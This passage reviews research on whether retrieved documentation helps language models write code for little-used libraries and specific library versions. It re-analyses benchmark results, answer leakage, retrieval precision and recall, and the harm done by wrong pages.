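Over all 1,017 tasks on the four little-used libraries, the success rate works out at roughly 24% without documentation, 63% with five pages and 79% with the exact page. One published score behind the GeoPandas average must be a mistake. GPT-4o mini's 62.73% with five pages is identical to its Ibis score, and no whole number of successes out of 119 tasks gives that percentage.

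The paper emphasizes the relative gain of 83% to 220%, which mostly reflects how poorly the models did unaided. In percentage points, the gains on the four libraries are close together, from 34 to 41. Relative gains are even more misleading for single models. On Ibis, supplying the exact documentation page raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite from 4.9% to 61.5%, a relative gain of 1,169%. It raised the larger Qwen model from 23.0% to 87.6%, which is a smaller relative gain (280%) but a larger gain in points (64.6 versus 56.6).

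Documentation also helped on Pandas, where Chen and colleagues tested 139 functions. Without it, the models did much better on Pandas than on the little-used libraries, since public code is full of Pandas calls, but they still failed 44% of the Pandas tasks. Supplying the exact documentation page removed much of the difference between popular and little-used libraries. The gap between Pandas and Polars shrank from 38 points to 16, and the gap between Pandas and Ivy disappeared.

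Model strength mattered more here than in Ashik and colleagues' experiment. When given the exact documentation page for each Polars function, the larger Qwen model passed 88% of the tasks and the smaller one passed 48%.

### The answers were on the pages

These figures overstate the benefit of documentation because each page still contained the example from which the researchers had made the task. The `ivy.add` page, for instance, included the line the model had to write and omitted only the printed result. Chen and colleagues did this on purpose to estimate the most that retrieval could achieve, following CodeRAG-Bench, a benchmark that puts reference solutions into the pool of documents. Given the exact page, a model mostly had to recognise the example and copy one line. The shared lines also made the page easier for BM25 to find. The 21% failure rate under these conditions therefore needs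 explaining.

A smaller test removed the leak by using functions with at least two examples, one for the task and a different one for the page. Only Ivy had more than 100 such functions. For 133 Ivy functions, the researchers gave the models a page whose example produced a different output from the one the task required. They also added a fifth model, a version of Qwen 32B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

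| Model | No documentation (%) | Full page, different example (%) | Page without the example (%) | Example only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.6 | 83.5 | 84.2 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.6 | 79.0 | 82.7 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6 | 69.2 | 79.7 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44.4 | 66.2 | 78.2 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen 32B | 57.9 | 85.0 | 83.5 | 74.4 |

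The four original models' scores rose from between 41% and 56% to between 66% and 83%, an average gain of 28 points. The average gain was 49 points on all 238 Ivy functions, where the documentation page contained the answer. This suggests that copying the answer accounted for around 20 points of the gain on Ivy, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of functions differ.

Ivy is also the easiest of the four libraries for such a test. Its functions mirror those of PyTorch and TensorFlow, so a model that finds the right Ivy function can often guess how to use it. Chen and colleagues could not repeat the test on Polars or Ibis, which have too few spare examples. As a partial substitute, one variant of the main experiment deleted the examples from the exact page, which also removed the answer. Depending on the library, the larger Qwen model then passed 56% to 84% of the tasks, compared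 with 23% to 51% without documentation and 79% to 90% with the full page. A description and a parameter list alone evidently helped this model, the strongest of the four, a lot.

An example that showed a different use from the one the task required did some harm. Without the example on the page, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite solved 14 more of the 133 tasks, and the smaller Qwen model solved 16 more. In the failures that Chen and colleagues examined, the models had often overlooked how the task differed from the example and copied the wrong usage. The two stronger models solved only one and five more tasks without the example, and the reasoning model solved two fewer. That drop may well be chance, though the model did adapt the example to the task in its written reasoning.

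One such failure involved `ivy.conv1d_transpose`, a neural network operation with a step size (the stride) and a rule for handling the edges (the padding). The task called for a stride of 2 and `'SAME'` padding, but the only example on the page used a stride of 1 and `'VALID'`. The larger Qwen model changed the stride but kept `'VALID'`. It also wrote `strides=2`, although the function accepts `strides` only by position, according to its description. When the researchers added four more examples, two with `'SAME'` and two with `'VALID'`, the model got both details right. This is one case, and the new examples included the padding the task needed, but it supports their advice to document each function with several varied examples.

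### What each part of a page contributes

To see which parts of a page matter, Chen and colleagues damaged the pages in nine ways and repeated the main test with BM25's top five results. The table shows how much the success rate changed relative to intact pages, as a range across the four models. A change of −50% means half as many successes.

| Change to the pages | Four little-used libraries | Pandas |
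|---|---|---|
| Examples deleted | −75% to −58% | −51% to −36% |
| Parameter lists deleted | 0% to +3% | −4% to +3% |
| Descriptions deleted | −10% to +3% | −4% to +7% |
| Prefix `func_` added to the function's name in the prose | −8% to −3% | −3% to +2% |
| Same prefix added in the examples | −37% to −5% | −20% to 0% |
| Function's name replaced by a synonym in the prose | −14% to −7% | −8% to +1% |
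| Function's name replaced by a synonym in the examples | −13% to −3% | −7% to −2% |
| Nonexistent parameter added in the prose | −6% to −2% | −11% to +5% |
| Parameters renamed in the prose | −14% to −5% | −6% to 0% |

Deleting the examples from the documentation lowered pass rates by far the most, but much of the drop came from worse retrieval. BM25 had relied on code that the examples shared with the tasks. Without examples, the larger Qwen model passed 22% to 39% of the tasks with BM25's five pages and 56% to 84% with the exact page. At the low end, BM25's pages were no better than no documentation. On Ivy they were clearly worse. The model passed 51% of the tasks unaided but at most 39% with the five pages.

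Deleting the parameter lists did no harm and sometimes helped a little. This is consistent with a test in which the example already shows the correct call, so it is weak evidence about pages where the example is missing or shows something else. In the Ivy test without the leak, however, the four original models did better with the description and parameter list but no example (81% on average) than with the example alone (69%).

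Liu and colleagues found the opposite order with their newly changed APIs, which differences between the tests could explain. They kept only tasks that their main model could not solve unaided. By contrast, an Ivy function often works like a PyTorch function the model knows, so the model may lack only its name and signature. The Ivy test also deliberately used examples that gave a different result.

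The wrong names and parameters are closer to outdated documentation. When the prose had the `func_` prefix and the example had the right name, the models usually followed the example. When the prefix was in the example, GPT-4o mini and the smaller Qwen model lost 37% of their successes, while the larger Qwen model lost 5%. With synonyms, which look nothing like the original, a wrong name in the prose reduced success slightly more than one in the example. Chen and colleagues suspect that models then use the rest of the page to decide which name is right.

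The researchers conclude that models tolerate mild errors in documentation, but their test was lenient. They changed parameters only in the prose, so the example still showed the correct ones. On a real outdated page, the prose and the example probably both use the old name, and none of the nine changes reproduced that. Python also lets programs pass many arguments by position, so a wrong parameter name in the documentation affects only calls that name the argument, such as `bw=1.5`.

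Most of the errors did less harm on Pandas, presumably because the models could fall back on what they had learned in training.

### Failures that remained

When BM25 had returned the right page, most failures came from choosing a function from one of the other four pages. A Polars task required `starts_with`, which checks the start of a string. BM25 also returned the page for `ends_with`, and the larger Qwen model called that instead. The model passed when it was given only the right page.

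Other errors remained even when the prompt included the exact documentation page. One Polars task required `s.rolling_quantile(quantile=0.33, window_size=3)`, which computes a quantile over a sliding window of three values. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite wrote this call with an unnecessary `min_periods=1`, so its output did not match the expected result. The larger Qwen model wrote the call correctly.

All four models failed on `ewm_std`, a Polars function for a moving standard deviation in which older values count for less. Several of its eight parameters are alternative ways to set how fast the weights decay. The larger Qwen model used `span` where the task required `com`, although the example on the page used `com`. The decay depends on a factor α, which is 1/(1 + `com`) or 2/(`span` + 1), so the number 3 gives α = 1/4 as `com` and α = 1/2 as `span`. Seaborn's `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` are easy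 to confuse in the same way. Wrong parameters were also the most common API error in the failures that Ashik and colleagues examined.

Documentation also caused the models to fail some tasks they had solved without it. The larger Qwen model lost 42 of the 1,017 tasks this way and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite lost 40, about 4% each, while retrieved pages turned 45% and 47% of the tasks from failures into successes. The losses are a small share of all tasks because the models had solved few of them unaided. The larger Qwen model had solved about 310 and lost roughly one in seven of those, while DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite had solved about 150 and lost more than a quarter. These fractions are approximate, since the paper's counts of repaired tasks and its success rates for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite disagree by at least four points. Still, the risk is probably higher than 4% for a model that already performs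 well on a library.

### From little-used libraries to new ones

Chen and colleagues show that a model with little knowledge of a library can learn a single call from a short page. Writing a program with a new library also requires finding out which functions serve a goal and, usually, combining several of them. The experiment supplied all the code except one line, and it showed what that line should return by giving the exact output, which few programmers have before they write the code.

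A side experiment on Polars removed some of this help. GPT-4o turned each example into a plain-language request, and the models had to write the whole snippet from it. The average success rate rose from 21% without documentation to 43% with the five pages BM25 retrieved, a gain about half as large as on the one-line tasks. The documentation pages still contained the answers, but BM25 found the right page for less than a third of the requests. A real user's wording would probably match the page less well, because GPT-4o had seen the page while writing each request.

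The two libraries that Zhang and colleagues chose, `ndonnx` and `numba-cuda`, make a harder and more realistic test. Both came out in June 2024, and the researchers used versions from December 2025 and February 2026. People wrote the tasks as plain-language requirements and left out any that a single obvious call would solve. The average task needs 4.6 functions in `ndonnx` and 6.7 in `numba-cuda`, and about nine tests check each solution. Even when given exact specifications of every required function, the five models solved only 13% to 53% of the tasks on the first attempt, depending on the model and library.

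The number of calls per task could account for much of the difference. Suppose that a model with the right page writes each call correctly 80% of the time, about the rate in Chen and colleagues' exact-document condition, and that the errors are independent. It would then get all the calls right in $0.8^{4.6} \approx 36\%$ of the `ndonnx` tasks and $0.8^{6.7} \approx 22\%$ of the `numba-cuda` tasks. The three smallest models that Zhang and colleagues tested averaged 40% and 19%. The close match is partly luck, because errors in one program are not independent and these specifications had no examples. Still, a model can clearly score high on single calls and low on whole programs.

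Zhang and colleagues also found that, without documentation, 26% of those three models' `ndonnx` calls went to functions that do not exist. With the specifications, this fell to 1.6%, helped by a prompt stating that the task required only the listed functions. For `numba-cuda`, the rate fell from 8.3% to 2.4%. But the solutions used only 47% of the required functions in `ndonnx` and 53% in `numba-cuda`. Some tasks can be solved with plain code. Even allowing for that, the specifications nearly stopped the models from inventing functions but did much less to make them use the ones they needed.

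Whether a library counts as little-used also depends on the model. Kadam (2026), in *Option-GRPO*, tested Qwen3-32B on 12 niche Python libraries, all released before the model's cutoff of about February 2025. Kadam tested the model's knowledge with 200 fill-in questions per library, such as the name of the method that filters rows in Daft, a library for tables. The model answered 10.5% correctly, compared with 91.5% for NumPy. On programming tasks, it passed 28.5% unaided and 44.8% with retrieved documentation. Kadam generated the tasks from the libraries' source code rather than from documentation examples, so the retrieved pages should not have contained the answers. The gain of 16 points is less than half of what Chen and colleagues found with five pages. Kadam's tasks include full programs as well as single calls, so leaked answers are not the only difference between the two studies.

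GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both newer than Qwen3-32B, each answered about 44% of the same fill-in questions correctly. GPT-5.5 met Kadam's 25% threshold for already knowing a library on 9 of the 12 libraries, and Opus 4.8 met it on 10. On the Python library for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, Qwen3-32B scored 4% and the other two scored 82% and 84%. The models that Chen and colleagues tested are older still, and newer ones were probably trained on far more Polars code, so the success rates of around 20% without documentation are likely out of date.

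Only two of Kadam's libraries, Surya (computer vision) and Tracecat (security), were still unfamiliar to both newer models. Kadam gave the models retrieved pieces of each library's source code. Judging from the published margins, the better model passed about 58% of the Surya tasks and 42% of the Tracecat tasks on the first attempt. Kadam did not test the models with the exact documentation, so it is unclear how many failures came from retrieval and how many from the way the models used the retrieved code.

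## End-to-end retrieval tests on version-specific problems

In everyday programming, a program has to find the right documentation page, and the model then has to write code that works in the installed version. An end-to-end test measures both steps together by whether the final code passes. The most thorough published end-to-end test for library versions is GitChameleon 2.0, the benchmark that contains the violin plot problem. Misra and colleagues released it in July 2025 and presented an updated paper, with a few newer models, at a conference in July 2026.

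### 328 problems, each tied to one version

The benchmark has 328 Python problems on 26 libraries for scientific computing, data science and web development. Its predecessor, as Misra and colleagues note, had 116 problems with a single test each. The researchers wrote the new problems by hand in about 350 hours. They chose popular libraries with detailed changelogs and searched these for breaking changes. For each change they wrote a short task, some starter code and a reference solution. They left out changes that don't affect how a program calls the library, such as a more stable internal routine. Most changes in mature libraries are of this kind.

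An AI coding agent built on GPT-4.1 wrote the hidden tests, with access to web search and the required library versions. The researchers fixed faulty tests by returning the errors to the agent, asking GPT-4o, or correcting them manually. GPT-4.1 was also one of the models tested, but without documentation it did no better than the closest competing models, so any advantage was probably small.

The prompt includes the library, version and task, but not what changed. One PyTorch 1.9.0 problem is to compute the logarithm of the normal distribution's cumulative probability, using another library if PyTorch has no function for it. That version has none, so the reference solution uses SciPy's `norm.logcdf`. Claude 3.7 Sonnet computed the probability and then took its logarithm, which fails for very negative inputs because the probability rounds to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a `log_cdf` method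 that PyTorch's normal distribution doesn't have.

Most reference solutions are little more than a few library calls, so the problems test knowledge of the API more than programming skill. The scores of a dozen models support this, correlating moderately (rank correlation 0.55) with scores on SWE-bench, where models repair real software bugs, and weakly (0.21) with scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems.

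Most of the models had already seen all of these versions in training, so a retrieved page often only shows them which familiar form to use. A small gain from documentation here is therefore weak evidence of how much it would help with a library version released after training.

### Searching 536 documents

The researchers attached documentation to every problem, with one document for 140 problems, two for 168 and three for 20, making a pool of 536 documents. For each problem, the system searched the pool with an OpenAI embedding model, following Zhou and colleagues' method, and added either the best match or the best three to the prompt. The main results use three, which worked better than one for most models.

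Every document in this pool belongs to some problem, which makes the pool easier to search than real documentation. The full documentation of 26 libraries would add thousands of pages that no problem needs. But some problems have nearly the same wording and differ mainly in the version, which makes the search harder. The version number is only a small part of the text that the embedding has to capture. The search returned about half of the relevant documents.

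Misra and colleagues did not run an exact-document condition, so their scores don't separate failures of the search from failures to use a page.

### Success with and without retrieved pages

The table covers the ten models for which the paper reports both conditions. The ± figures are standard errors, which measure the uncertainty from having only 328 problems.

| Model | No documentation (%) | Three retrieved pages (%) | Gain (points) | Additional problems solved |
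|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 ± 2.8 | 58.5 ± 2.7 | 10.0 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 ± 2.8 | 56.7 ± 2.7 | 6.7 | 22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 ± 2.8 | 56.1 ± 2.7 | 7.3 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.1 ± 2.6 | 55.2 ± 2.8 | 17.1 | 56 |
| Grok 3 | 48.2 ± 2.8 | 54.3 ± 2.7 | 6.1 | 20 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 43.6 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.7 | 8.8 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 ± 2.8 | 52.1 ± 2.8 | 3.0 | 10 |
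| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.2 ± 2.7 | 48.8 ± 2.8 | 4.6 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.2 ± 2.6 | 43.3 ± 2.8 | 6.1 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 33.8 ± 2.6 | 37.8 ± 2.8 | 4.0 | 13 |

On average, three retrieved pages raised the success rate from 44% to 52%. With the pages, GPT-4.1 solved about 192 problems instead of 159 and left 136 unsolved. Across the 31 models that ran with three pages, success ranged from 11.6% to 59.4%. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest rate, but it has no score without documentation for comparison.

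Retrieval improved results by up to 10% for the models in the main table, which is the gain the researchers report, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, which appears in the appendix, gained 17 points.

The Flash result may be largely due to a low baseline. The scores without documentation come from one run in which the model always chose the most probable next token. When the researchers let it choose more randomly and averaged ten runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 46.4%, which would make its gain about 9 points. The same procedure lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's baseline from 50.0% to 41.0%, which would raise its gain to about 16 points. A single run is evidently unreliable for the Gemini models, whereas the baselines of the five OpenAI models in the table moved by three points or less.

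Chance alone could explain some of the smaller gains. If each model's two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.9 points, and only three of the ten gains would exceed twice that. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller because both runs used the same problems. All ten models also improved, which would be unlikely if retrieval did nothing.

A more awkward problem is that the two conditions used different prompts. The baseline prompt asked for well-commented code and an explanation, while the retrieval prompt asked for minimal code without comments and told the model to respect the version constraints. Nobody ran the retrieval prompt without the pages. When the researchers tried to improve the baseline prompt automatically, the scores of four OpenAI models changed by between −2.1 and +3.7 points, so wording could account for a few points in either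 direction.

With the pages, GPT-4.1's API hit rate, the share of solutions that call every API in the reference solution, rose from 46.8% to 51.8%, half the increase in its success rate. Some of the gain in success rate may therefore have come from better use of functions the model already called, or from the change of prompt.

### Which models gained

Misra and colleagues conclude that smaller models are worse at using retrieved documentation. Retrieval improved GPT-4.1's success on seven of the ten libraries with the most problems, GPT-4.1-mini's on five and GPT-4.1-nano's on three. The models' overall gains from retrieval follow the same order.

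The pattern doesn't hold outside that family. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained more than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least against the single-run baselines, and GPT-4o-mini gained twice as much as GPT-4o. The comparison by library is also rough, because no library has more than about 40 problems. In a library with 20 problems, a ten-point gain means two more problems solved. Documentation doesn't seem to bring weak models level with strong ones. GPT-4.1-nano with three pages of documentation still solved fewer problems than GPT-4.1 with none.

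### Failures by kind of change and by library

The researchers also broke down success rates by kind of change and by library for five models without documentation and two agents that could search the web. None of these runs used the 536-document pool, so the breakdowns mostly show which problems were hard for models relying on their training, not which kinds of change the retrieved pages helped with.

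New features were the hardest kind of change, with success rates of 25% to 50% depending on the model. Changes in behaviour were the easiest, at 55% to 65%. Renamed functions and changed arguments fell in between.

The result for behaviour changes is surprising because they were the hardest kind of change in Liang and colleagues' Rust experiment, even with API information in the prompt. One possible reason for the result is that cautious code often works in several versions. In one SciPy problem, the task was to check whether every matrix in a batch is invertible. The reference solution passes the whole batch to SciPy's `det` function, while Gemini 2.5 Pro looped over the matrices one at a time. The loop gives the right answer whether or not `det` accepts a batch, so a model can pass without knowing what changed.

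Many new-feature problems have the opposite difficulty, because the model has to know that a function does *not* exist yet. One problem called for a Bessel function in PyTorch 1.9.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing out its reasoning first, assumed that this version already had `torch.special.i1` and wrote code that raised an error when it was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used SciPy instead and passed. Retrieval is poorly suited to fixing such mistakes, because the documentation for version 1.9.0 has no page for the missing function, and a page from a later version would make the mistake more likely.

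Every system did very well on NumPy and noticeably worse on the web frameworks Django and Flask. Misra and colleagues attribute NumPy's result to the amount of public code that uses it, and suggest that web frameworks have more complex abstractions. As an example, they compare two solutions for Flask 3.0.0, which changed how programs customise JSON handling. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set an attribute called `app.json.encoder`, which Flask 3.0.0 doesn't have, while Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly used the new interface.

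The contrast is weaker than it looks because Claude's code appears to belong to a different problem, about sets instead of matrices, and the starter code for Gemini's problem already contained the new class. Claude's error still illustrates the fault, since Claude tried to use an interface that the stated version had removed.

A version's release year made little difference between 2021 and 2023, which is consistent with nearly all the benchmark's versions predating the models' cutoffs.

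### Version benchmarks that do not run the code

Two benchmarks from 2024 posed similar problems on a larger scale, but scored the code without running it. *VersiCode* found that GPT-4o and LLaMA 3 had significant trouble writing code for a given library version. It introduced a string-based metric called critical diff check. The paper left retrieval for future work, so its results don't show whether documentation helps.

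Kuhar, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *LibEvolutionEval*, tested supplying models with documentation. They collected code that used eight Python libraries, worked out which version each piece was written for, and had models fill in a missing API call. Most of the roughly 35,000 examples used PyTorch or the plotting library Matplotlib. In one example, a model's call to solve a system of equations was correct for PyTorch 2.2 but wrong for PyTorch 1.2.

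The models completed each piece of code under three conditions: with only the surrounding code, with a comment stating the library version, and with the version plus three retrieved API entries. An embedding model chose the entries from documentation sorted by version, and the prompt included their signatures and parameters. The score is F1, which combines the share of the model's API expressions that are correct with the share of the correct expressions that the model produced.

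| Model | Library | Code only (F1) | With version number (F1) | With version number and three API entries (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-7B | PyTorch | 68.8 | 69.3 | 73.3 |
| StarCoder2-7B | Matplotlib | 69.7 | 70.1 | 75.4 |
| Mistral-7B | PyTorch | 65.8 | 66.0 | 67.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Matplotlib | 60.2 | 61.2 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | PyTorch | 64.3 | 64.8 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | Matplotlib | 52.5 | 53.1 | 66.7 |

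Kuhar and colleagues write that stating the version significantly improved accuracy, but the gain was never more than about one point. Adding the retrieved entries raised accuracy by another 1.6 to 13.6 points. These gains are similar to those on GitChameleon, although the two scores measure different things.

The researchers generated the search queries by showing Claude 2 the correct answer and having it describe the programmer's intent without revealing the function's name or arguments. Programmers don't have the answer when they write a request, so their descriptions would usually be less exact, and the experiment probably overstates how well such a search would work in practice. The researchers also didn't check whether the completed code ran.

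Even with retrieved entries in the prompt, StarCoder2's scores varied from one version to another. The researchers attribute this to the model's uneven training data and to the embedding models, whose ability to find the right entry also varied by version.

The study also shows that a model can do poorly on either older or newer library versions. On Matplotlib functions that were about to be removed, StarCoder2 scored 38.6 for 2019 versions and 57.1 for 2023 versions, compared with 61.8 and 66.1 on all functions. It had apparently learned the older API less well or lost it. CodeGen, an older model with a 2022 cutoff, scored 56.3 on newly added functions for 2022 versions but only 41.4 for 2024 versions, while its overall score hardly changed.

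### Newer models

The updated GitChameleon paper adds results for two newer models tested without documentation. Gemini 3 Flash solved 55.2% of the problems, the highest score without documentation and the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash with three retrieved pages. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 43.6%. Misra and colleagues did not test either model with retrieval, so it is unclear whether it would help Gemini 3 Flash as much as it helped Gemini 2.5 Flash.

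Cipollone and colleagues tested the models of early 2026 more broadly, though without a retriever. To build LibEvoBench, they used about 70,000 dependency files (lists of the library versions a project uses) from public repositories to find the most used versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Many of these versions were several years old. For each one, they compared the official documentation with the installed package to record which functions existed and what parameters they took. Depending on the library, between 33% and 71% of the functions were added, removed or changed during the period studied.

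Two of the tasks measure knowledge directly. In one, the model names a function from a description with the name removed. In the other, it lists from memory all the parameters a function takes in a given version. The table shows the results for PyTorch, scored by exact match for names and by F1 for parameters.

| Model | Naming unchanged functions (%) | Naming changed functions (%) | Parameters of unchanged functions (F1) | Parameters of changed functions (F1) |
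|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 85.3 | 60.0 | 86.8 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.6 | 54.8 | 83.9 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 84.3 | 95.7 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.3 | 73.5 | 92.1 | 75.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7 | 79.8 | 94.8 | 84.4 |

GPT-4.1, the model with the best-documented gain on GitChameleon, trailed by about 25 points on changed functions, while GPT-5.5 trailed by 8 to 10. Documentation therefore has less room to help a 2026 model with these three libraries than it had to help the models in the GitChameleon table. However, PyTorch is very popular and the benchmark covers versions that were already widely adopted, so these figures are weak evidence about new or obscure libraries.

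When GPT-5.5 named the wrong function, it almost always gave either another function that exists in the requested version or one that never existed. Functions from a different version made up at most 1.1% of its answers on changed APIs. Cipollone and colleagues suggest that uncertain models fall back on common functions that exist in most versions. Parameters from other versions were more frequent, making up about 4% to 6% of those GPT-5.5 listed from memory for functions whose signatures had changed.

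Some retrieval systems search only when the model requests it. Cipollone and colleagues argue that a model looks up documentation when it detects a gap in its knowledge. A familiar function that still runs in the installed version does not reveal such a gap, so it does not prompt a search.

### Frameworks that change quickly

The libraries in these benchmarks are mature, and the models had years of code to learn from. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) instead studies LangChain, AutoGen and similar frameworks for building applications on top of language models. These frameworks reorganise their code often. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 write a LangChain program that answers questions about a PDF file, three of its import statements, the lines that load parts of a library, did not work in the current version.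 The classes existed, but LangChain had moved them. `PyPDFLoader`, for example, is now in the `langchain_community` package.

They then examined 100 programs that Mistral, DeepSeek and other models wrote for tasks taken from public repositories. Of these, 84 had at least one import error, and the total was 228:

- 93 imports gave the wrong location for something that exists.
- 79 were missing although the program needed them.
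- 28 referred to something that does not exist.
- 17 used an outdated interface.
- 11 were unnecessary.

Only the wrong locations and the outdated interfaces are likely to be version errors, and they make up just under half. A missing import is an ordinary coding mistake, and an unnecessary one is usually harmless.

Majdoub and colleagues built a system that supplies documentation automatically. One component works out which libraries a task needs, then retrieves and filters their documentation. A second writes the code, and a third uses feedback from compiling the program and installing its dependencies to find and correct errors. On 300 tasks with five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, the system produced 38% to 55% fewer library errors than plain prompting. Code correctness rose by up to 16%.

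The comparison does not isolate the effect of the documentation, because the baseline also lacked the checking step. The researchers removed one component at a time and found that each contributed. The gap between the two results is plausible because a system can remove half the errors and still leave many programs broken. The faulty programs in the earlier sample averaged 2.7 errors each, and one bad import can stop a program from running.

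## How retrieval precision and recall limit the gain

Retrieved documentation raised GPT-4.1's success rate on GitChameleon from 48.5% to 58.5%. This average mixes problems for which the search found the right page with problems for which it did not. A short formula separates them:

$$\text{success} = r \times s_1 + (1 - r) \times s_0$$

The gain from retrieval is $r \times (s_1 - s_0)$, where $r$ is the chance that the right page reaches the model, $s_1$ is the success rate with that page, and $s_0$ is the success rate without it. If the page raises the success rate by 20 percentage points and the search finds it half the time, the gain is 10 points.

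### An estimate for perfect retrieval

Misra and colleagues report a recall of 50.1% for GPT-4.1's run with three pages. If we use that figure for $r$, the 10-point gain is about half of what perfect retrieval would give, and $s_1$ is 48.5 + 10/0.501, or about 68%. With perfect retrieval, GPT-4.1 would then solve about 225 of the 328 problems instead of 192, and better retrieval would not fix the other 103.

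There was no exact-document run to check the estimate against, so it depends on its assumptions. The formula assumes that a wrong page does no harm. If wrong pages lowered the score by five points on the problems where the search failed, the same data would put $s_1$ at 73%. The formula also assumes that problems on which the search succeeds are as hard as the others, and that the pages caused the whole gain, although the two runs used different prompts. If the new prompt alone added three points, $s_1$ would be about 65%. The standard error of the gain is up to 3.9 points, and dividing by $r$ doubles it to nearly 8.

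### Retrieval figures that do not fit together

The value of $r$ is uncertain. With three retrieved pages, the highest precision and recall for any model are 41.9% and 50.7%, with a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.62. GPT-4.1's figures are slightly lower, at 41.2%, 50.1% and 0.61. Precision could not have exceeded 54.5%, because the search retrieved 984 documents and the 328 problems have only 536 relevant documents between them. The search reached about three quarters of that maximum.

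The reported recall of 50.7% is too low to be consistent with the reported precision of 41.9% if both measures follow the standard definitions and the search always returned three different documents. A precision of 41.9% means that about 412 of the 984 retrieved documents were relevant. Recall averaged over problems is lowest if these 412 are concentrated in the problems with several relevant documents, where each document counts for less. In that extreme case, the search finds all 396 documents for the 188 problems with two or three, and only 16 documents for the 140 problems with one. Recall is then complete for 204 problems and zero for the other 124, an average of 62%. The paper gives no formula for either measure.

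A problem's reciprocal rank is at most 1, and it is 0 if no relevant page came back. GPT-4.1's mean of 0.61 therefore shows that at least 61% of problems received a relevant page. "Recall" may be the share of problems whose first retrieved page was relevant, since its margin of error, ±2.8 points, is the margin a yes-or-no measure would have over 328 problems. In that case, the mean reciprocal rank implies that 72% to 83% of problems received at least one relevant page.

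| Reading of $r$ for GPT-4.1 | $r$ | Estimated success with perfect retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall as reported | 0.50 | 68 |
| Smallest share of problems with a relevant page that fits the reciprocal rank | 0.61 | 65 |
| Share of problems with a relevant page, if "recall" describes the first result only | 0.72 to 0.83 | 61 to 62 |

If wrong pages do no harm, better retrieval would thus add between 2 and 10 points to GPT-4.1's 58.5% and leave about a third or more of the problems unsolved. The lower rows are a little pessimistic, because some problems need two pages and a search that found only one counts as a success.

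The search does not depend on the model that writes the code, so precision and recall should be the same for every model. Most models are within a point or two of each other, but OpenHands LM has a precision of 25.9% and a recall of 33.7%. Some pages or runs were apparently lost for a few models.

### One page or three

Retrieving more pages raises recall and usually lowers precision. Each GitChameleon problem has at most three relevant documents, so three pages can cover them all. But 308 of the 328 problems have fewer than three, so at least one of the three pages must be irrelevant.

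In the extended results from Misra and colleagues, 12 of the 19 models tested with both one page and three did better with three, six did worse and one did the same. This is a weaker pattern than their statement that three pages were better in almost all cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 8.5% to 49.4%, but its one-page run looks broken. Among the other 18 models, the median change was less than one point. GPT-4o gained 3.9 points and GPT-4.1-mini gained 1.9, while GPT-4.1-nano lost 0.3.

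Three models scored 6 to 10 points lower with the extra pages. They also have some of the lowest retrieval figures in the table, so missing pages or failed runs may explain the drop better than distraction does.

### What a wrong page costs

*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* tests the assumption that a missed page is harmless. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues set the retriever's accuracy themselves and measured how the results changed. Their benchmark, CloudAPIBench, has 622 short Python tasks, each requiring one function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. They counted how often each function occurs in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. The published percentages imply 205 common functions (more than 100 occurrences), 267 rare ones (at most 10) and 150 in between. A call counts as valid if its name and arguments fit the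 function's signature. The researchers did not run the calls, so a valid call could still do the wrong thing.

The model first drafts a call without help, and the draft becomes the search query. The system returns the right page in a fixed percentage $r$ of cases. Otherwise, it returns the page BM25 ranks highest among the others, which usually resembles the right one. With one page per task, precision and recall both equal $r$.

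Most of the experiments used StarCoder2-3B, a small open model. Without documentation, 41.8% of its calls were valid, compared with 87.1% when it was given the right page every time. The page needed only a description and a list of arguments, about 95 tokens in all. Supplying the full 685-token documentation instead raised the score by less than two points.

When the page was right half the time, the formula predicts the midpoint of those two figures, 64.5%. The model scored 54.5%. Working backwards, it must have produced valid calls only about 22% of the time when it received a wrong page, roughly half as often as with no page at all. The formula therefore needs a separate term, $s_w$, for success with a wrong page:

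$$\text{success} = r \times s_1 + (1 - r) \times s_w$$

Retrieval helps only if this exceeds $s_0$, which requires

$$r > \frac{s_0 - s_w}{s_1 - s_w}$$

For StarCoder2-3B over all tasks, the threshold is about 0.31, but it depends heavily on how well the model already uses the function. On rare functions, retrieving the right page half the time raised valid calls from 11.6% to 46.1%. On common functions, it lowered them from 84.4% to 67.3%, and the researchers found that the retriever had to be right more than 80% of the time to break even. If the formula holds, the 67.3% rate and the 80% break-even point imply that the model wrote valid calls to common functions about 96% of the time with the right page and about 39% with a wrong one, so documentation could raise the rate by about 12 percentage points or lower it by about 45.

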